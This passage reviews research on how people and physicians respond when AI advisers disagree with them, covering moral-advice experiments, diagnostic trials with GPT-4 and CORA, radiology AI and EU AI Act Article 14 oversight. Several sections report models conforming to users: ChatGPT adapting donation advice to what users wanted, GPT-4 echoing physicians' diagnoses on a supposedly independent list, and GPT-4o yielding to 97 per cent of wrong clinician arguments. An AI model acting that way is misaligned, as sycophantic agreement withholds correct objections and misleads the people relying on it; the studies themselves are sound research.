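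People mostly kept their choices, but less often when the advice went against those choices. In dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, opposing advice mainly changed the minds of people who had chosen the sacrifice, while those who had refused hardly ever reversed their decision. Advice from ChatGPT and from the human adviser had similar effects. People changed their minds more often when they found the advice helpful, but they rated its helpfulness while reconsidering, so they may have called it helpful because it had changed their minds.

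*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted AI advisers less than human ones, but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice.

The University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* reports that people expect artificial advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning readier to judge actions by their overall consequences. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future. Someone who holds this theory of AI might dismiss its objection as cold calculation. The two labels were equally persuasive, which suggests that people seldom do this once they have read the advice, but none of these experiments compared people who held the theory with people who didn't.

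### Advisers that share a person's values

A chatbot can agree with someone about what to do and disagree about why, or the other way round. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, call the first kind of agreement decision alignment and the second reason alignment. (Several of them also worked on *Critical or Compliant?*, the experiment on flawed reasoning.)

The 121 participants, from the US and the UK, first completed a questionnaire about their values. The researchers used the scores to work out which option each person's values favoured in eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation. For each dilemma, participants read replies from three AI advisers and said which one they would want to ask about a similar decision. The table gives the replies for someone who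 values caring for others above achievement, with each adviser's share of choices across all eight dilemmas.

| What the adviser shared | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and values | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about Maya | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Values only | Stay at home | You can sustain the friendship better if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

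The adviser that shared people's values but recommended the opposite decision was the most popular, and its lead over each of the others is unlikely to be due to chance. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to consider an alternative, as long as the adviser bases its argument on values they hold. If so, users might be more willing to consider a chatbot's objection to their plan if it appeals to what they already care about.

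However, participants never said what they would do. The "opposite decision" was the opposite of what the questionnaire predicted, and people don't always act as it predicts. Someone who cares a great deal about friends might still stay at home to prepare, and only one of the three advisers recommended that. If people privately preferred the unpredicted option 40 per cent of the time and always picked an adviser that agreed with them, the results would look the same without anyone seeking disagreement. Asking participants for a decision before showing them the replies would settle this.

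The experiment also measured which adviser people chose to ask, not whether any adviser changed their minds. A person can enjoy reading an opposing view and still do what they had planned.

In a later part of the study, participants considered new tasks, such as replying to a hostile public comment or screening job candidates, and could refuse to use any adviser. They refused 12 per cent of the time when they would only consult the adviser, and 38 per cent when it would act for them on the same tasks. They refused 27 per cent of the time when it would draft replies to friends who had asked for advice, though these were different situations. The third of participants who most strongly preferred one of the competing values to the other refused a draft 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the third with the weakest preferences.

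Among people who did pick an adviser for these tasks, the one that shared only their values no longer led, and no other adviser was clearly preferred. Participants may want an adviser to agree with their decisions when it will act for them. But they had to choose without seeing how any adviser would handle the new tasks, so the change may have had nothing to do with giving the adviser control. All the choices were hypothetical.

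### Reported and observed behaviour

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a trial led by the UK AI Security Institute in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their own health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice. The figure was 62 per cent among those who rated their problem as very severe.

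These figures make chatbots look far more influential than the donation experiment does. Maier and colleagues found that people with a chance to win a real £97 lottery prize gave similar shares of it to charity whether they had talked to ChatGPT or to a person. A third group, who had talked to nobody, gave £4.60 more on average than the ChatGPT group. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with ChatGPT having lowered donations by as much as £10. In the two advice groups, the preference people stated before the conversation accounts for about two thirds of the variation in what they finally gave.

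Much of the contrast may come from what the researchers counted, because a person can follow advice without changing their mind. Suppose 100 people consult a chatbot, which endorses what 85 of them already planned and opposes what the other 15 planned. If 68 of the 85 carry out their plan and 7 of the 15 change theirs, then 75 people can truthfully say they followed the advice, but a before-and-after measure would count only the seven whose plans the chatbot changed.

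In the hobby group, where nobody had asked for help with a problem, 59.5 per cent still said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The 16-point gap between the groups shows that the kind of conversation affected these reports, but the trial had no group that faced a personal problem without a chatbot. People may also misremember what they did, or say what they think researchers want to hear.

An average donation has the opposite weakness, because it can hide changes. If a chatbot persuades one person to give £20 more and another to give £20 less, the average stays the same. The decisions also differed, because people in the UK trial chose a problem of their own and had weeks to act on the advice, while donors made one choice that the researchers had set.

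These differences could explain the contrast, but they don't show how much of the 75 per cent was due to real influence. To measure that, Luettgau and colleagues would have needed to record people's intentions before the conversation and check what they did afterwards.

We can't learn much about objections from either study. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT affirmed what 87 per cent of users were planning, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question to the same model directly, it allocated the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with users, it suggested an average of £36.70. Its direct answer was far from what most users wanted to do, but they rarely encountered that disagreement because the model adapted to them.

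### Whether feelings would help

People who attributed more feelings to ChatGPT switched their answers less often on population questions, but Colombatto and colleagues suggested that attributing feelings to it might make people more willing to take its advice on personal matters. None of these experiments on moral and personal advice tested that suggestion, because none measured or varied how much feeling people attributed to a model and then recorded whether they heeded its objections.

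In Aydin and Malle's study, people who thought the AI adviser more sincere and benevolent were no more persuaded by it. This is only a hint, because a person can think an adviser benevolent without thinking it feels anything, and the study used legal cases about strangers rather than personal matters. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which trust depended on how well a chatbot's communication style matched the severity of the situation, but trust has been a poor guide to influence in moral matters.

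People who attribute feelings to a model could be more likely to heed its objections for two reasons. For example, a chatbot might warn someone who plans to miss a relative's funeral that they may regret it. If they think the chatbot knows what regret is like, they may take the warning as coming from experience. Or they may go to the funeral to avoid upsetting the chatbot, much as some students spared the robot's tower, but that reason has nothing to do with whether they would regret staying away.

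Someone who dismisses the warning because the chatbot feels nothing could also be ignoring good evidence about how people tend to feel after missing a funeral. A model can learn this from many people's accounts without ever having felt regret.

### What would count as being right

The experiments on populations and hotel reviews had an answer key, so researchers could count how often people switched to right and wrong answers. Aydin and Malle's two legal cases had no answer key, and were chosen because people in a pretest were almost evenly divided about them. Without a key, researchers can't use the earlier formulas, which require knowing how often the model is right, and they can't calculate discrimination.

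A person's stated values can't show which choice is right. Park and colleagues' advisers could use concern for Maya to argue either for going to her party or for staying at home. The majority view can't show which personal choice is right either, since most people might reasonably take a job that would make a particular person miserable.

The person's own later judgement is a more promising standard, because they have to live with the result. The UK trial came closest to using it. At the follow-up, researchers asked participants whether the advice they had followed had made them feel better. Those who said they had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale, but so did those in the hobby group. Two to three weeks later, people who had discussed a personal problem also had no better well-being than those who had talked about hobbies.

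Feeling better is an imperfect sign of having chosen well. Someone who keeps a promise to their uncle may be unhappy about losing $100 and still be glad they kept their word. People also tend to justify what they have already done, which can make their later approval meaningless as a test of the advice. If everyone came to approve of whatever they chose, everyone who later preferred the model's option would have switched to it, and everyone who later preferred their first choice would have kept it. Discrimination would then be a perfect 100 points, even if the chatbot had picked its advice at random.

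Researchers could avoid much of this problem by randomly choosing who hears an objection. If 78 out of 100 people who heard one still approve of their decision a year later, compared with 70 out of 100 who heard none, the objections probably helped. Both groups will have justified their choices to some extent, so that habit alone wouldn't produce the gap. But the comparison would show only the average benefit, not which people should have listened. An objection that changes what someone values may also change how they judge the outcome, so researchers could ask people beforehand what would make them regret the decision and compare their later judgement with those answers.

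Landes and colleagues argue that how someone reaches a moral view matters as well as which view they reach. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because an ethics professor says so. They think deferring to a language model is especially inappropriate, because it produces text from statistical likelihoods, whether or not the text is true. This description of the model is close to the pattern-matcher theory, but they don't conclude that people should ignore the model, since a person who weighs the reasons it gives is relying on their own judgement.

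By this standard, someone who considers the chatbot's case for the $300 offer responds well even if they still sell the laptop to their uncle. Taking the higher offer only because the chatbot recommended it doesn't meet the standard, even if the seller is pleased with the money. Slider ratings don't distinguish the first person from someone who ignored the advice, or the second from someone who was convinced by it, so researchers would also need to ask participants for their reasons.

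Some moral disagreements depend partly on a fact. The person may be keeping the promise because they think their uncle would be hurt if they broke it. If the chatbot objects that he might not mind, they can check by asking him.

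## Physicians who overruled a model that was right

Researchers can check doctors' diagnoses by giving them cases that other doctors have already solved. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work on up to six difficult cases based on real patients. In the study, run in late 2023, half the physicians, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources.

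The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a researcher gave GPT-4 the same cases directly, its median score was 92 per cent, so most of the physicians would have scored higher by copying its answers.

For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders gave points for every part without knowing who or what had written the answer, so the scores are not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. The GPT-4 group may have done somewhat better on the final diagnosis alone. Their odds of getting it at least partly right were 1.9 times as high as the other group's, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

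### Two readings of the chat logs

The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024) describes the one case the researchers published. A 76-year-old man had severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walked. The pain had started a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon and gave him heparin, a blood thinner. He felt feverish and tired, and tests showed new anaemia and a build-up of waste products that healthy kidneys remove. The correct diagnosis was cholesterol embolism, in which fragments of cholesterol break off an artery wall and block blood vessels.

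Adam Rodman, a co-author of the trial, had expected chatbots to help doctors with such cases. After seeing the results, Rodman read the physicians' conversations with ChatGPT and concluded that they "didn't listen to AI when AI told them things they didn't agree with". In Rodman's reading, they tended to keep their own diagnosis even when GPT-4 pointed out something that didn't fit it, which would mean they relied on GPT-4 too little.

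Jonathan Chen, another co-author, also noticed in the conversations that many physicians were using GPT-4 like a search engine, asking questions such as whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. Only a fraction of them pasted in the whole case and asked for a full answer.

These are competing explanations, because a physician who never asks for GPT-4's diagnosis can't overrule it. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than the other group, while GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher, so they closed about a ninth of the gap. That would have happened if they had all seen GPT-4's full answer and adopted it in one case out of nine, or if they had seen it in only one case out of nine and adopted it every time. The researchers didn't collect each physician's diagnosis from before GPT-4 replied, so the trial can't distinguish these possibilities or give a switch rate.

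Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain the gap. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the physicians had no training in writing prompts. Unfamiliarity with ChatGPT is another possible explanation, since eight of the 50 physicians had never used it. Those who used it more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, and the rest scored half a point lower. This would fit with practice helping, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two groups run from −7 to 16 and from −8 to 7, so the evidence is very weak.

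The physicians may also have been averse to algorithms. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that highly trained experts tend most strongly to override algorithmic advice, which fits the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiments. But Goh told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that physicians in another trial seemed "willing, even welcoming" towards AI tools. Both could be true, because a physician can welcome a tool and still prefer their own diagnosis.

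Nobody asked the physicians what they thought GPT-4 was. Typing short factual questions into it fits the lookup theory, but it could also be a habit from years of using search boxes. We can't safely infer the theory from the behaviour, just as Kempton couldn't from thermostat settings. If some physicians did hold the lookup theory, it probably did harm before any disagreement arose, because they would have had no reason to ask GPT-4 for a diagnosis and so would never have learned that its diagnosis differed from theirs.

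### A second opinion that sets out the disagreements

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring scheme with 70 other physicians. They gave GPT-4 a long set of instructions but didn't retrain it. The physicians first watched a demonstration of how to paste a whole case into the system.

In one group, 43 physicians wrote their own answers and then pasted them in along with the case. In the other group, 27 physicians saw GPT-4's answers before writing their own. GPT-4 then produced a synthesis that listed the candidate diagnoses, marked whether each came from the physician, GPT-4 or both, and summarised the evidence for and against each one. The first group saw this synthesis straight away, while the second could choose whether to look at it.

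Suppose a physician thinks the man with the painful calves is bleeding internally because of the heparin. Bleeding could explain his anaemia and back pain. If GPT-4 replies only "cholesterol embolism", the physician has a rival diagnosis but no reasons to judge it by. A side-by-side comparison can show that bleeding doesn't explain why his calves hurt when he walks, whereas blocked arteries do. The physician can check this against the case without having to trust GPT-4.

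Checking can also show that the model is wrong. One participant noticed that GPT-4 had described the patient as having a fever when his temperature was only 99.6 °F, and GPT-4 withdrew the claim.

Physicians scored 85 per cent when GPT-4 gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources. The 75 per cent comes from the second group's answers before they saw GPT-4's opinion, because no separate group worked without AI. GPT-4 alone scored between 87 and 90 per cent, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

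Everett and colleagues also tracked how the second opinion changed physicians' final diagnoses and next steps, which they scored from 0 to 4. Scores rose in 52 of 146 cases (36 per cent) and fell in 12 (8 per cent). The rises were also larger on average, totalling 102 points against 13 lost. Physicians already had full marks in 61 cases, and scores rose in about three in five of the remaining 85.

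A physician's score could improve for reasons other than heeding a disagreement. GPT-4 may have agreed with the diagnosis and suggested a more useful test, or the physician may have improved the answer just by reviewing it. But the physicians did respond to what they read. Fourteen of the 43 typed nothing beyond the required input, and all 14 still changed some answers.

Some disagreements never reached the physicians, apparently because GPT-4 moved its answers closer to theirs. It was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering what the physician had written. To check whether it had, Everett and colleagues compared physicians' first answers from 29 second-opinion cases with GPT-4's lists of diagnoses. GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it had seen the physician's answers, and in 3 per cent when it had not seen any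 physician's answers. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 per cent.

The sample was small (14 cases against one, for diagnoses) and covered only two of the six patients. GPT-4 also listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of the physician's and still add two. Even so, a physician who sees their own ideas on a supposedly independent list may become more confident in them for no good reason. This may partly explain why physicians scored 8.9 points higher on diagnoses and next steps when GPT-4 went first. Another reason, Everett and colleagues suggest, is that GPT-4's answers are more persuasive before a physician has settled on one.

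The order also seems to have affected how physicians talked to GPT-4. Those who wrote their own answers first more often thanked it or sent messages such as "Yes, that is a great thought". But they didn't score higher than the others, and people can be polite to a machine without believing it has a mind.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted how often physicians gave way in a disagreement, whereas Everett and colleagues only scored answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They could then change their answers after seeing those from CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

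The physicians adopted CORA's answer 64.3 per cent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and gave up their own answer 35.4 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Their discrimination, the difference between these rates, was about 29 points, compared with fewer than 3 in the population experiment. The physicians knew the subject and could read the sources, whereas the people judging populations saw only the name of a country.

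The physicians would have raised their accuracy to 87.5 per cent by accepting every answer CORA gave. CORA was right and the physician wrong in 171 decisions, and the reverse was true in 48. The physicians missed 61 of the 171 possible corrections and gave up 17 of their 48 right answers, so they lost more than three times as many correct answers through under-reliance as through over-reliance.

Physicians were much more likely to accept CORA's answer, right or wrong, when they thought that at least one of its citations supported it. In those cases they adopted 77 per cent of its corrections, but also gave up 65 per cent of their own right answers when CORA was wrong. When they thought that no source supported its answer, they adopted 34 per cent and gave up 8 per cent. Looking for support was sensible, since CORA was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most raters saw support and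 on 66 per cent of the others.

The physicians judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. This means we can't be sure the citations caused the switching. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports that physicians trusted a model less when its reasoning lacked evidence, even when its diagnosis looked right, which fits the idea that citations matter.

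### Errors planted in the advice

*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) presents a series of trials with physicians who had taken a course on AI. In the first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan completed the study. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4 per cent, and those without it scored 42.6 per cent. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who had access to it. Physicians can also make mistakes by following a model.

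Qazi credits the training with the improvement, but both groups had taken the course, so the difference between them shows the benefit of having the model. Measuring the effect of the course would require a third group that had the model but no training.

The next trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Each physician worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each one. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

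Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9 per cent, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases. Those who received the flawed set scored 73.3 per cent, and their first choice was right in 76.1 per cent of cases. These averages include the three cases without errors. If the planted errors didn't affect those cases, the second group must have been right in only about 62 per cent of the flawed ones. The drop may have been steeper for physicians who looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

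In the talk, Qazi compares the group that received errors with "unassisted physicians", but the other group had ChatGPT's advice too, so we don't know whether the flawed advice was worse than none. The researchers also didn't record physicians' first answers, so we can't calculate a switch rate for this trial either.

The course presumably gave these physicians a more accurate theory of language models than most people have, but many still followed bad advice. The training may have helped, but there was no untrained group to compare them with. Telling physicians to be more sceptical would be a poor remedy. It might have helped in this trial, where half of one group's recommendations were wrong, but it would have made the physicians who used CORA miss even more corrections.

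A warning that varies from case to case could avoid this problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the outputs of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these two cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

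The trial can't show how much each cue contributed, but the traffic light seems more likely to have helped. A benchmark score is the same for every case, so it can affect how willing physicians are to follow ChatGPT but can't help them identify bad recommendations. A high score would have been misleading here, because half of the recommendations were wrong. The traffic light could draw physicians' attention to the flawed recommendations and so help them distinguish those from the good ones.

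The light might work less well in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so the three models that rated the recommendations probably hadn't made the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models may make it too, and the light may be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

### Radiologists and the weight of a prediction

Radiologists have worked with AI for longer than most doctors, mainly with programs that read images rather than language models. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists examine chest X-rays in an experiment that Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) describe in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and did not account for the overlap between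 the AI's information and their own.

Overlap matters because two readers of the same image don't provide independent evidence. Suppose a shadow leads a radiologist to put the odds of disease at three to one, and the AI flags the X-ray only because of the same shadow. If the radiologist treats the flag as new evidence of equal strength, she will raise the odds to nine to one, when they should stay at three to one.

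Under the earlier formula, the mistakes that a radiologist and an AI share make each disagreement stronger evidence for the more accurate of the two. Radiologists who ignore these shared mistakes will therefore give too much weight to agreement from an AI that is more accurate than they are, and too little to its disagreement.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* also reports estimates suggesting that people give AI more weight the more accurate they believe it is. This belief about the AI's record is different from a folk theory of how it works.

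Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists at an American health system that introduced an AI program for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with the program 97 per cent of the time when it found no clot and 84 per cent of the time when it found one. The share of flagged clots they rejected fell from 30 per cent in the first year to 12 per cent by the second.

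The physicians may have learned that the program was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. The rejection rate isn't enough to determine which, because it doesn't show who was right. Such programs detect about 88 per cent of clots and correctly clear about 86 per cent of scans without one. If 15 in every 100 patients had a clot, the program would flag about 13 of them, along with about 12 patients who had none. Nearly half its flags would be wrong, so rejecting 30 per cent of them would be too few. The same rate could be too high if the program were more accurate or clots were more common.

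Even after years of using the program, some radiologists rejected half of the clots it flagged while others accepted nearly all of them, and these differences had no clear link with experience. Radiologists who moved their cursor over about a quarter of the program's alerts to look at them agreed with its flags 91 per cent of the time. Those who looked at 8 per cent of alerts and those who looked at 45 per cent both agreed 81 per cent of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who looked at the fewest alerts bypassed the program, while those who looked at the most checked it closely.

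Underweighting AI advice doesn't always cancel out the benefits of AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with radiologists' usual readings. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. The clinics had evidently reorganised the work around the AI, so the gain may have depended little on how readily individual radiologists changed their minds.

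### What changed between the trials

Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial seem to have benefited much more from GPT-4 than those in Goh and colleagues' trial. The table shows how far the assisted physicians in each trial closed the gap between unaided physicians and the model. A group that copied the model's answers in a random half of cases would close about half of the gap.

| Help that physicians had | Physicians without it (%) | Physicians with it (%) | Model alone (%) | Share of gap closed (%) |
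|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 74 | 76 | 92 | 11 |
| Custom GPT-4, physician first | 75 | 82 | 87–90 | 47–58 |
| Custom GPT-4, model first | 75 | 85 | 87–90 | 67–83 |
| Language model after AI training | 43 | 71 | 83 | 71 |
| CORA with citations | 71 | 83 | 87.5 | 71 |

The comparison is rough, because some figures are medians and others means, and the last row comes from multiple-choice questions. Chance may also explain part of the difference. Physicians gained 2 points with ordinary GPT-4 (95 per cent confidence interval −4 to 8) and 6.8 points with the custom version as a second opinion (4.0 to 9.6), so the true gains could be about the same.

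If the improvement is real, the workflow is the most obvious reason for it. Everett and colleagues had physicians paste in the whole case, encouraged them to challenge GPT-4's conclusions, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with theirs. They didn't test these changes separately. The comparison may not have been the most important change, because physicians who saw GPT-4's answers first could skip it and still scored at least as well as the others. Nearly everyone in the trial saw GPT-4's answer to the full case, whereas in 2023 only a fraction of physicians had thought to ask for one.

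Physicians don't always need a special workflow to benefit from a model. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians made treatment and testing decisions, some with GPT-4 and some without. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

The physicians had changed too. In Goh and colleagues' trial, 16 per cent used ChatGPT at least weekly. A year later, 39 per cent of Everett and colleagues' participants used generative AI that often, and experience may have changed their ideas about it. Neither team asked physicians what they thought GPT-4 was, though 91 per cent of Everett and colleagues' participants said before the trial that they were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning.

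The workflow could have changed some physicians' theories. Someone who thinks of GPT-4 as a search engine may stop doing so after pasting in a case and getting back five ranked diagnoses with arguments. But the workflow can help even if their theory doesn't change. A physician who still believes GPT-4 looked up its diagnosis can see that diagnosis next to their own and notice that it explains the painful calves.

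## What human oversight requires when the model is right

Physicians who keep their own diagnosis after reading a model's are using a power that European law will soon guarantee to people who oversee some AI systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. It won't help a tenant who asks a chatbot about a deposit, but it shows what worried lawmakers about disagreements between people and AI systems.

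### What Article 14 asks for

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

1. understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems;
2. remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
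4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt or stop it.

This list does not include the opposite mistake, overriding a correct output. The duties to help people understand a system's capacities and interpret its output come closest, since someone who knows a system is usually right has a reason to hesitate before overriding it. The article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and rejecting a correct warning can endanger health too. A lawyer could argue from this that providers should also guard against under-reliance, but the text contains no explicit requirement to do so.

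The article is similarly one-sided about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Dismissing a match requires no such confirmation. That makes sense where a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest, but it would be a bad rule for drug overdose warnings, where dismissing the output is usually more dangerous than acting on it.

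These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. For some of those products, the Commission may limit the oversight requirements if other EU law protects people at least as well. The amendments also require organisations to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

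### Better understanding, more errors

When Rismani and colleagues varied what people knew about a writing assistant, those who learned how it worked handed in cover letters with more errors. This conflicts with Article 14's apparent assumption that people who understand a system will oversee it better.

The participants knew little about AI writing tools. They had up to 20 minutes to apply for a customer service job, and whenever they pressed the Tab key, an AI assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. Some participants watched a four-minute video on using the assistant, while others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked. A quiz confirmed that people who saw the longer video had learned more about how the assistant worked.

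The two groups used their control over the assistant similarly, asking for suggestions about equally often, editing them about equally heavily, and writing around 60 per cent of the text themselves. But 22.6 per cent of the suggestions accepted by people who had seen the longer video were flawed, compared with 14.6 per cent for the others (p = 0.084). The difference was clearer relative to the length of the letters (p = 0.015), at roughly three flawed suggestions in a 300-word letter instead of two. Researchers who rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone found no significant difference.

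Both groups accepted flawed suggestions less often than the 40 per cent expected from picking at random, so they were still checking, and the longer video at most weakened their scrutiny. Even that is uncertain, because 67 per cent of the group with the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42 per cent of the other group. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

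Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. The longer video may also have taught the wrong thing, because it explained where suggestions came from but not how often they contain mistakes, which a proofreader needs to know. The researchers recommend features that show the quality of a suggestion or prompt people to reflect, rather than longer explanations of how the assistant works.

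The experiment planted mistakes in the assistant's suggestions, so it tested only the half of oversight that involves rejecting bad suggestions. The assistant never pointed out a mistake that the writer had made, so we can't tell which group would have been better at heeding a correct objection.

### Flaws in the answer key

An overseer has to compare a model's answer with something, usually their own answer or an expert's, and that can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints, got the final answer right on 49, at an average cost of under $3.

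A model and an expert can disagree without either having made a mistake. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers made the grading key accept each convention the models had used. If they had accepted only the expert's version, they could have marked a correct answer wrong.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that regrading by experts revealed broken evaluations, and that models are close to the highest possible scores on leading physics benchmarks. Experts' own errors matter more as models improve. Suppose experts' solutions are right 96 per cent of the time, a model's 98 per cent, and their errors are independent. By the earlier formula, the model is right in about two thirds of the cases where they differ. Even an expert with an excellent record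 would be wrong to assume that a mismatch is the model's fault.

A model's success at physics calculations is much weaker evidence of how well it does other kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

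An overseer needs to know a model's record on the kind of question at issue. The physics results are a good reason to recheck a calculation when GPT-6 Astra disagrees with it, but not to rewrite a research plan. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) includes planning a research project and designing graphics among its example tasks. If a model objects to a colleague's research plan, the colleague may well be the better judge.

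### Models that back down

A correct objection is of little use if the model withdraws it as soon as someone argues. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how models respond to disagreement using 61 published medical cases. After a model chose a diagnosis, a simulated clinician argued for another. The researchers counted how often a model that was wrong switched to the correct diagnosis, and how often a model that was right switched to a plausible wrong one.

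GPT-4o accepted 100 per cent of the correct arguments and 97 per cent of the wrong ones. GPT-5 without extra reasoning accepted 86 and 46 per cent. Reasoning for longer before replying made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also harder to correct, and it accepted only 26 per cent of the correct arguments and 6 per cent of the wrong ones. The models' discrimination, the gap between the two rates, was 3 points for GPT-4o, 41 for GPT-5 without extra reasoning and 20 with it.

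In the earlier example, the model is right in 27 of 34 disagreements. Suppose the user argues back every time and the model gives way at the rates above.

| Model | Correct objections it keeps (of 27) | Mistaken objections it keeps (of 7) | Share of kept objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | 14.7 | 1.0 | 94% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | 25.3 | 5.2 | 83% |

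A user of GPT-4o would almost never face a lasting disagreement, so they would lose nearly all the corrections. Whenever GPT-5 without extra reasoning kept disagreeing, the user would have strong evidence, but the model would drop 12 correct objections. With more reasoning, it would keep most of those objections, but also most of its mistakes. Real users argue less skilfully than the simulated clinicians, so the actual rates would differ.

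No way of arguing with a model is obviously safe. When a clinician favoured a wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without extra reasoning abandoned the correct one 46 per cent of the time if the clinician gave reasons and 16.5 per cent if the clinician just asserted it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, gave way less often to reasons (43 per cent) than to a bare assertion (74 per cent).

Some disagreements never appeared because the model had already seen the clinician's view. When models saw a clinician's mistaken reasoning along with the case, they became less likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 30 points for GPT-4o. Similarly, in Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 repeated physicians' ideas in a list that was supposed to be independent. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for a diagnosis before sharing the clinician's.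 Adding a sentence saying that the clinician was unsure recovered most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models tested.

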